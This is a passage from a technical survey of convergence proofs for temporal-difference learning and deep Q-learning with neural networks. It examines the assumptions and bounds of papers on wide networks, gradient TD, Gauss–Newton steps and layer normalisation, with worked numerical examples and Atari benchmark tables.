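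Uniform random training has only the correct solution in their environment, although it fails in the one-state example. Neither way of collecting data is safe in general. Mehta and Meyn suggest running the algorithm many times and keeping the policy that performs best.

### Wide networks and a fixed exploration policy

Cai and colleagues extended their 2019 theorem on TD to Q-learning with the same wide ReLU network, the same projection onto a ball around the starting weights and the same averaging at the end. The transitions are independent draws from the long-run distribution of a fixed exploration policy. Since the greedy policy differs from this one, they need a new assumption. For some $\nu>0$ and any two weight settings $W_1$ and $W_2$ in the ball,

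$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat Q(s,a;W_1)-\hat Q(s,a;W_2))^2\big]$$
$$\ge(\gamma+\nu)^2\,\mathbb E\big[(\max_{a}\hat Q(s,a;W_1)-\max_{a}\hat Q(s,a;W_2))^2\big],$$

where $\hat Q$ is the linearised network. The Bellman operator followed by projection then shrinks the average gap between two estimates by a factor of at least $\gamma/(\gamma+\nu)$, and the rest of the lazy-regime proof carries over. The squared distance to the fixed point shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, plus the same width terms as for TD.

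Cai and colleagues call the assumption strong and say they know of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning. To see why it is strong, suppose two weight settings give the same estimates except for one action in a small region of states, where that action has the highest estimate under both. The left side counts the difference only when the exploration policy picks that action, while the right side always counts it. The policy must therefore pick the action there with probability at least $(\gamma+\nu)^2$, which is more than 98% for $\gamma=0.99$. The same holds for every other action that could have the highest estimate. Since these probabilities can't sum to more than 1, the assumption requires $\gamma<0.71$ with two such actions and $\gamma<0.32$ with ten.

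This limit may not apply to a narrow network, which might be unable to change one action's values without changing others. But the theorem needs a wide network and a large radius for its fixed point to be accurate. A richer network comes closer to making isolated changes, which makes the exploration assumption harder to satisfy.

Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, removed two other restrictions by allowing ReLU networks of any depth and, provided the exploration policy mixes quickly, training on a single trajectory. Their algorithm keeps each layer within a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ of its starting weights. The squared distance between the linearised estimate and its fixed point, averaged over the run, is of order $1/\sqrt T+m^{-1/6}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the width term takes 64 times as many neurons.

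Xu and Gu replace the assumption of Cai and colleagues with the condition $\Sigma_\pi\succ\alpha\gamma^2\Sigma^*_\pi(\theta)$ for some $\alpha>1$, using the network's gradients at initialization as features. The 2026 correction does not undermine this version, because Xu and Gu define $\Sigma^*_\pi(\theta)$ with the action whose linear estimate is largest in *absolute* value. When $\theta$ is the difference between two weight vectors, the absolute value of this single action's estimate bounds the gap between their maximum estimates, so the factor of 2 is unnecessary. The limit on $\gamma$ for rich networks still applies.

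Their second theorem, which bounds the distance to the true optimal values, needs a correction. Its proof assumes that applying the Bellman operator and then projecting shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ at every state and action. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error by this factor, but the projection is only guaranteed not to increase the average error, so the combination need not shrink either one. One can instead bound the largest error over actions by the average error divided by the smallest action probability. The theorem then holds with a larger constant, which grows when the exploration policy rarely takes some action.

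The projection also limits which values the network can learn. The gradient's length is of order $\sqrt m$ and the projection lets the weights move only by order $1/\sqrt m$, so training can change an output by at most roughly a constant at any width. The optimal values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Xu and Gu say that infinitely wide networks recover the optimal values, but when $\gamma$ is near 1 these values may lie far outside the set the projection allows.

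### Starting next to the solution

Both of these theorems assume an exploration policy fixed in advance. In *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) let the data change with the network. Their algorithm freezes the target network and collects data with an $\varepsilon$-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the highest-rated action otherwise. It then takes several gradient steps with momentum, copies the weights into the target network and repeats with a smaller $\varepsilon$.

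The analysis assumes that some weights $W^*$ represent the optimal values exactly and that training starts close to them. It also assumes that each minibatch consists of independent draws from the long-run distribution of the current policy, so the replay memory holds no data from older policies. Under these assumptions, each copy of the weights into the target network multiplies the distance to $W^*$ by at most $\gamma+c(1-\gamma)$, where $c$ sets the level of exploration, until the error reaches a floor proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ transitions in the memory.

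Zhang and colleagues conclude that more exploration lets training start farther from the solution but slows convergence. The theorem requires $c\le(1-\gamma)^2$, so for $\gamma=0.9$ the factor per copy lies between 0.900 and 0.901. Exploration therefore hardly affects the guaranteed speed within the range the theorem covers.

This result holds only near $W^*$, where the frozen-target loss curves upward in every relevant direction and gradient descent moves toward the minimum. It does not cover weights farther away, where there may be bad minima and flat regions. The starting weights must lie within a distance of order $\rho\|W^*\|/K$ of $W^*$, where $K$ is the number of neurons per layer and $\rho$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\nabla Q\,\nabla Q^\top$ at $W^*$. For one hidden layer and $d$ inputs, $\rho$ can be at most $1/(K^2d)$. With 10 neurons, 4 inputs and the constant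 in the distance bound set to 1, that distance is at most 0.025% of the length of $W^*$, and random starting weights are much farther away than that.

With two or more hidden layers, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output unchanged, as with $c$ and $w$ in the two-weight network. The loss is therefore flat in some direction, so $\rho$ is zero and the region permitted by the stated condition contains only $W^*$. A corrected theorem would have to exclude such directions.

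When a reviewer objected that the starting condition was demanding, Zhang and colleagues replied that it is the state of the art for such non-convex problems. They also derive a case in which the error vanishes with a finite memory, but this cannot hold when transitions are random, because the sampled targets remain noisy even at $W^*$. In their experiments on the Atari game Pong, the shortfall in score fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, as predicted. The experiments could not check the starting condition, because nobody knows $W^*$ for Pong.

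### One gradient step per target

In a November 2026 paper, Li and colleagues prove that a finite-width network can learn a good policy from a random start, with one SGD step per target and no projection. Each task lasts $H$ steps, or stages, and every stage has its own network with one hidden ReLU layer. In each round, the agent plays $n$ new episodes with uniformly random actions and draws $b$ of the recorded transitions. It then takes one SGD step on all the networks at once and copies them into the targets. After $K$ rounds, it stops learning and follows the greedy policy for the remaining episodes.

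The environments are built so that the agent has to discover a hidden direction. An observation $x$ is a point on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, and the action $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Only the last stage pays a reward:

$$r=\tfrac12+\frac{a\,g(x)}{8D},\qquad g(x)=\frac{(u^\top x)^2-1}{\sqrt{d(d-1)}}.$$

The unit vector $u$ is unknown, and $D\ge2$ measures the environment's complexity. The best final action is $+1$ if $x$ lies far enough along $u$ in either direction, and $-1$ otherwise. Earlier actions slightly shift the distribution of the next observation, making the next stage's features more or less likely to take large values.

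Under random play, every action before the last stage is worth exactly $\tfrac12$, so there would be nothing for ordinary evaluation to learn there. Taking the maximum over actions creates a signal. Once the last network's estimates have the form $c\pm\beta g(x)$, their maximum is $c+\beta|g(x)|$, which correlates with $g$ because $g$'s positive values are larger in magnitude than its negative ones. The previous stage can therefore learn to steer toward observations with large $g$ even while the last network's $\beta$ is still far too small, and each earlier stage can likewise learn from a later one that is still improving.

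Most of the speed comes from training the hidden weights. With $d=4$ and $H=10$, a step that updates all the weights closes on average about 0.18% of the gap to the quadratic signal, while a step that updates only the output layer closes 0.018%.

After $K$ rounds, the largest error at any stage is at most

$$e^{-\lambda K/(16H)}+\text{(sampling and width errors)},$$

up to a shift that is the same for both actions. Here $\lambda$ is at least a constant divided by $d$, which makes the first term $\exp[-\Omega(K/(Hd))]$. For $d=4$, $\lambda$ is about 0.072, and reducing this term a hundredfold takes about 1,000 rounds per stage. The other errors shrink with more episodes per round, more draws and wider networks, but their bound *grows* with $K$, so training longer without more data eventually weakens the guarantee. The shift may be as large as the rewards themselves. The theorem therefore bounds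 errors in the comparison between actions, and the values may still be wrong.

The comparison determines the policy, and Li and colleagues turn the theorem into a bound on regret, the total reward lost over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is of order $d^3H^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, including the reward lost while exploring. Exploration takes a number of episodes proportional to $n$, while the remaining error adds about $T/\sqrt n$ to the regret. The two balance when $n$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, which gives the exponent $2/3$. A thousandfold increase in $T$ therefore reduces the bound on the average loss per episode about tenfold.

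For $d=4$, $H=10$ and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's sufficient condition on $T$ is met only at about $10^{26}$ episodes, even with its unstated constant set to 1. The networks must also be so wide that each neuron's weight vector moves by only a tiny fraction of its starting length. The useful learning still happens in the hidden layer, through the combined effect of these small movements, as is typical of the lazy regime.

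These results may not carry over to environments where early decisions matter more. With $d=4$ and $D=2$, each stage's actions matter at most $1/96$ as much as those of the next stage, so about 99% of the possible gain comes from the final decision, despite the long horizon. The best policy earns at most about 0.52 per episode, compared with 0.5 for random play.

Using a separate network for each stage also prevents an update from changing its own target, because the target comes from the next stage's network. The last stage is a regression on fixed targets. The two-state linear model diverged because raising one estimate also raised its target, which cannot happen here. DQN lacks this protection because it uses one network for every time step.

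Random exploration works in these environments because actions barely affect where the agent goes. With $D=2$, the probability density of the next observation stays within 12.5% of uniform whatever the agent does, so random play covers all observations. If a reward required choosing correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, random play would find it about once in a million episodes. An agent in such a task has to use its estimates to decide where to explore. Its training data then depend on its weights, as they did in the one-state example, where mostly greedy training could settle on the wrong action.

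## Algorithms changed so that convergence can be proved

Most of the theorems so far apply to the semi-gradient update and restrict the network, the data or the starting weights. One can instead change the update so that a standard convergence argument applies. Several such changes stop the divergence of plain TD, but they usually lead to slow learning or to a limit that may be far from the true values.

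### Differentiating the target as well

The most direct change is to follow the full gradient of the mean-squared Bellman error. Baird proposed this under the name "residual gradient" in the 1995 paper that contains his star-shaped counterexample. From each state $s$, the method draws two independent next states, $s'$ and $s''$, and makes the update

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big(r+\gamma V(s';\theta)-V(s;\theta)\big)$$
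$$\times\big(\nabla_\theta V(s;\theta)-\gamma\nabla_\theta V(s'';\theta)\big).$$

On average, this is gradient descent on a fixed loss, so the usual theory of SGD applies. For a smooth model and suitable step sizes, the gradient of the loss tends to zero, whatever distribution the starting states come from. As with any non-convex loss, the weights may end up at a poor stationary point.

On the spiral where on-policy TD diverged, full-gradient descent moves the estimates inward, toward the true values, because the mean-squared Bellman error is about $0.25\,\|V\|^2$ at every point. But it needs about 12,500 units of time to shrink the estimates tenfold, whereas under TD they became infinite in 2.9 units.

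The full gradient can also learn slowly on problems other than the spiral. Suppose a lookup table overestimates every state's value by $e$. On-policy TD lowers each estimate in proportion to the Bellman error, $(1-\gamma)e$. The full gradient does the same when the agent leaves a state, but it also raises the estimate by $\gamma$ times as much when the agent arrives there. The net correction is proportional to $(1-\gamma)^2e$, which is 1/100 of TD's when $\gamma=0.99$.

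Because of the double-sampling problem, a step that uses only one next state per visit also reduces the variance of the targets. Suppose a start state leads with equal probability to state A, where the episode ends with a reward of 1, or to state B, where it ends with a reward of 0. With $\gamma=0.9$ and unlimited data, a lookup table converges to about 0.78 for A and 0.22 for B, instead of the correct values of 1 and 0.

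### A second set of weights

In 2009, Maei and colleagues found a way to descend the projected Bellman error with one next state per visit. Write $\phi$ and $\phi'$ for the gradients of $V$ at $s$ and $s'$, and let $\Sigma=\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]$. Since the nearest function in a nonlinear class is hard to compute, they project onto the tangent plane at the current weights, which gives

$$\mathrm{PBE}(\theta)=\mathbb E[\delta\phi]^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb E[\delta\phi].$$

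This is a product of averages, so its gradient has the double-sampling problem too. The solution is to learn one of the factors. A second weight vector $w$, as long as $\theta$, estimates $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbb E[\delta\phi]$ by regressing the TD errors on $\phi$:

$$w\leftarrow w+\beta\,(\delta-\phi^\top w)\,\phi,$$
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big[\delta\phi-\gamma\phi'(\phi^\top w)-(\delta-\phi^\top w)\,\nabla^2V(s;\theta)\,w\big].$$

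The first term in the update of $\theta$ is ordinary TD. The second corrects for the target's movement. The third accounts for how the tangent plane turns as the weights change, and it is zero for linear models. This algorithm is called TDC, for TD with gradient correction. A similar algorithm, GTD2, replaces the first two terms with $(\phi-\gamma\phi')(\phi^\top w)$. *Nonlinear Distributional Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning* (2018) extends both algorithms to learn the whole distribution of returns.

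Maei and colleagues guarantee convergence only to "locally optimal solutions". Their theorem covers on-policy data with independent samples and gives no rate. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Two Timescale Value-based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) gives a rate for a minibatch version. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation*, Wang, Zou and Zhou (2021) prove a rate using one sample per step from a single off-policy trajectory. They correct for off-policy data by multiplying the terms that involve the next state by the importance ratio of the recorded action. Their algorithm stops at a random step out of $T$, where the expected squared gradient of the projected Bellman error is of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor. The error itself can still be large where its gradient is small.

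Wang and colleagues also assume that the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ stays above a fixed positive number at *every* setting of the weights. No ordinary network with a trained hidden layer satisfies this. If a neuron's output weight is zero, changing its incoming weights has no effect on the network's output in any state, so $\Sigma$ has a zero eigenvalue.

Gradient TD also learns slowly. On the spiral, even with $w$ always at its ideal value, TDC takes about five times as long as the full gradient to shrink the estimates. *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2009) says that the first linear version "can be very slow" on problems where ordinary TD converges, and introduces faster variants for that reason. The nonlinear version requires a second vector as large as the network, a second step size and a product with second derivatives.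 Few people use it, probably because of these requirements and because van Hasselt and colleagues never saw the permanent divergence it protects against in their Atari runs. It still has specialised uses. *Convergent NMPC-based Reinforcement Learning Using Deep Expected Sarsa and Nonlinear Temporal Difference* (2025), for example, applies it where the value function comes from the optimisation problem inside a predictive controller.

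### One Gauss–Newton step per target

Ke, Zhang and Wen (2023), in *Gauss-Newton Temporal Difference Learning with Nonlinear Function Approximation*, propose a compromise between plain TD and fitted Q-iteration. They replace the network by its linearisation at the current weights, solve that least-squares problem and move a fraction $\beta$ of the way to its solution. On a batch of $N$ transitions, the update is

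$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\big(\hat\Sigma+\omega I\big)^{-1}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\delta_i\,\nabla_\theta Q(s_i,a_i;\theta),$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the batch average of $\nabla Q\,\nabla Q^\top$ and the damping $\omega>0$ makes the matrix invertible. The step is thus the average TD update multiplied by an inverse matrix, which cancels the uneven response of the tangent kernel. If small weight changes can move all the estimates independently, then with exact expectations and no damping the new estimates are

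$$Q_{k+1}=(1-\beta)\,Q_k+\beta\,\mathcal T^\pi Q_k+O(\beta^2).$$

Apart from the curvature error, this update is the same as a lookup table's, so the contraction of the Bellman operator applies. In the earlier example with features $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$, plain TD diverges from every nonzero start, whereas the undamped Gauss–Newton step converges for every $\beta$ up to 1.

The matrix helps less when the model can move in too few directions. With a single weight, the matrix is a single number, so it changes the length of the step but not its sign. On the spiral, the weight still rises, by about $0.44\beta$ per step, and the estimates grow exponentially.

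Ke and colleagues describe the limit as the globally optimal Q-function. In their theorems, however, it is the value function $Q^\pi$ of a fixed policy, learned from independent on-policy samples. The theorem for networks covers one wide hidden ReLU layer, finitely many state-action pairs that all have positive probability, and inputs of which no two are parallel. With probability at least $1-p$,

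$$\|Q_K-Q^\pi\|_\mu\le\big(1-(1-\gamma)\beta\big)^K\|Q_0-Q^\pi\|_\mu$$
$$+\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\frac{\log(NK/p)}{\sqrt N}+\omega+m^{-1/6}\Big).$$

This is a last-iterate guarantee for the true value function, but only in the lazy regime. For $n$ state-action pairs and failure probability $p$, the width $m$ must be at least of order $n^3/p^2$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $p=0.05$, that is 400 billion neurons, ignoring constants. Even at that width, the width term adds about 1.2 to the bound for $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=1$.

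The method needs about $1/\varepsilon$ samples to reach a squared error of $\varepsilon$, an improvement on the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in earlier proofs for neural TD. The same three researchers removed most of this advantage in 2024 by proving a $1/T$ bound for projected TD.

A second theorem covers smooth models that need not be wide. It assumes the same eigenvalue condition as the TDC analysis, so it also excludes ordinary networks. Its bound includes a term for how badly the tangent plane can fit the Bellman update at the worst weights. The method is guaranteed to approach $Q^\pi$ only if that term is zero. Ke and colleagues also include the randomness of the next state in the term, though their proof would work without it.

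The exact step is impractical for a large network. A layer with 512 inputs, a bias and 512 outputs has 262,656 weights, and its block of $\hat\Sigma$ alone has about 69 billion entries. Ke and colleagues therefore use K-FAC, an approximation that the theorems don't cover. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's block from two small matrices, which have about 525,000 entries in total for this layer.

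They also do not cover Q-learning, which Ke and colleagues tested on recorded data from two simple control tasks. The table shows the average Bellman error. The last column gives the error when Gauss–Newton steps are combined with a slowly updated target network.

| Recorded data | Plain semi-gradient | DQN | Gauss–Newton | Gauss–Newton with target network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, full training | 757.93 | 0.60 | 3.03 | 0.51 |
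| CartPole, weaker policy | 97.78 | 0.66 | 1.51 | 0.58 |
| Acrobot, full training | 1.32 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Acrobot, weaker policy | 1.41 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

On CartPole, the new step prevented most of the plain update's error, but a target network prevented more, and combining the two worked best on all four datasets. The new step takes more computation, but it did not make training slower overall. On the full CartPole data, the combination reached the score threshold in 15 seconds, compared with 23 for DQN.

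### Layer normalisation with a weight penalty

Changing the network can also stabilise the update. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) study layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. They scale the result so that the normalised vector is never longer than 1.

Their stability condition concerns the derivative of the expected update $g(\theta)$. For every direction $v\neq0$ and at almost all weights, it requires

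$$v^\top\nabla g(\theta)\,v=\underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[(v^\top\nabla Q')(v^\top\nabla Q)\big]-\mathbb E\big[(v^\top\nabla Q)^2\big]}_{\text{off-policy part}}$$
$$+\ \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\delta\,v^\top\nabla^2Q\,v\big]}_{\text{curvature part}}\ <\ 0,$$

where $\nabla Q'$ is the gradient at the next state and action. On-policy data keep the off-policy part from being positive, by the inequality from linear TD. The curvature part is zero for linear models.

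If the condition holds everywhere, the update at any weights points partly toward the fixed point. If the step sizes also shrink and the weights are confined to a bounded convex set, the expected squared distance to the fixed point goes to zero from any starting weights. The algorithm therefore converges globally to a point where the expected update is zero, but Gallici and colleagues note that the values there may be incorrect.

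Layer normalisation limits the off-policy part. For a change $v$ in the output weights alone, write $a=|v^\top\nabla Q|$. If the activation after the normalisation has slope at most 1, the corresponding number at the next state is at most $\|v\|$, whatever the data. The off-policy part is then an average of terms no larger than

$$\gamma\|v\|a-a^2\ \le\ \tfrac{\gamma^2}{4}\|v\|^2.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ this is $0.245\,\|v\|^2$, so a penalty on the output weights slightly stronger than 0.245 cancels it under any sampling distribution. The two-state example with features 1 and 2 suggests that normalisation alone is not enough. When training updates only state 1, halving the features so that neither exceeds 1 reduces the growth rate from $0.35w$ to $0.0875w$, but the weight still diverges.

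The remaining terms shrink as the network widens. Gallici and colleagues prove that, with a penalty of any positive strength on the hidden weights, the condition holds above some finite width, which they do not specify. They also dispute a 2023 claim by Yue and colleagues that layer normalisation stabilises TD without a penalty.

This theorem guarantees stability, but whenever its stability condition holds on a set that includes the all-zero weights, training must converge to a value estimate of zero everywhere, whatever the rewards. When all the weights are zero, the network outputs zero and every gradient is zero. The gradients for the output weights are zero because the hidden neurons have identical values, which normalisation turns into zeros, and those for the hidden weights are zero because they contain the output weights as a factor. The penalties vanish too, so the all-zero weights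 are a fixed point, and the stability condition allows only one fixed point.

Gallici and colleagues warn that a large penalty on all weights pulls the solution toward zero, and advise using penalties sparingly. In a wide enough network, even a weak penalty on the hidden weights has this effect, because the TD updates to those weights shrink with width. The mean-field theorem of Settai and colleagues has a similar weakness.

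### Training without a target network

The experiments give a better reason to use layer normalisation. On Baird's counterexample, a network with 16 hidden neurons converged with normalisation and a small penalty. Most of the improvement came from normalisation, and the penalty made little difference by itself.

Gallici and colleagues then built PQN, an algorithm with neither a target network nor a large replay memory. It plays many copies of a game in parallel (128 for Atari) and trains on the new data. The table compares it with Rainbow, an extension of DQN that uses both, and with PPO, a popular method that trains the policy directly. A score of 100 corresponds to human performance.

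| Method | Frames | Hours per game | Gradient steps | Score on 10 games | Median on 57 games | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200 million | 2.5 | 780,000 | 165 | – | – |
| PQN | 200 million | 1 | 780,000 | 191 | – | – |
| PQN | 400 million | 2 | 1.4 million | 243 | 245 | 40 |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 100 | 12.5 million | 239 | 230 | 43 |

PQN matched Rainbow in a fiftieth of the time but with twice as many frames. On a stricter version of the Atari tests, in which some actions are randomly repeated, it needed 800 million frames to overtake Rainbow. Results also varied widely between games: PQN scored about 46,000 on Asteroids to Rainbow's 2,700, but 39,000 on Asterix to Rainbow's 428,000. Much of the speed comes from running many games in parallel. Adding a replay memory of a million transitions made training take about six times as long and didn't change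 the final performance.

These results show that a target network is not essential, but they do not test the theorem. Gallici and colleagues needed no weight penalty outside Baird's example. The theorem assumes a fixed data distribution, while PQN's data change with its estimates. PQN also uses multi-step returns, which performed significantly better than the one-step targets the theorem covers. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that longer returns greatly reduced soft divergence, so some of PQN's stability may come from multi-step returns rather than normalisation. Layer normalisation still contributes something, since removing it significantly lowered the Atari scores.

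### Proofs for fixed features, experiments with networks

Later work has adopted layer normalisation without extending the proof to trained networks. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations*, combine it with a tanh function after the first layer, which keeps that layer's outputs between $-1$ and 1. They also modify the Q-learning target and add connections that skip layers. Their algorithm matched or beat strong recent methods on many simulated control tasks.

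For the theory they return to linear models, explaining that networks are difficult to analyse. The estimate becomes

$$V(s;\theta)=\tanh\big(W\phi(s)\big)^\top\theta,$$

where the features $\phi$ and the matrix $W$ are fixed and training changes only $\theta$. They prove that TD with projection onto a ball converges to a fixed point. The tanh function plays little part in this, because its outputs are simply another set of fixed features. If those features are independent and the data on-policy, the 1997 theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy already gives convergence, without the projection.

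Lyu and colleagues also show that tanh lowers an upper bound on the variance of the update. But lower variance does not necessarily improve learning. For example, multiplying every feature by 0.1 cuts the variance by a factor of 100 for the same value estimates, but slows learning as much as dividing the step size by 100.

Their theorem on global convergence concerns a different algorithm, gradient descent on

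$$\mathbb E\big[(r+\gamma V(s';\theta)-V(s;\theta))^2\big]+\lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

For fixed features, this loss is quadratic in $\theta$, and the penalty gives it a unique minimum, which gradient descent approaches exponentially. But the method differentiates the target and uses only one sampled next state, so it has the bias of the single-sample full gradient. In the example with states A and B, the estimated values at the minimum approach 0.78 and 0.22 as the penalty goes to zero, while the true values are 1 and 0.

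To extend the result to a network, Lyu and colleagues replace the penalty with layer normalisation, arguing that regularising the weights is equivalent to regularising the representations. But normalisation is not equivalent to the penalty, because it limits the size of the features and still lets the output weights grow. Gallici and colleagues therefore needed a separate penalty on those weights.
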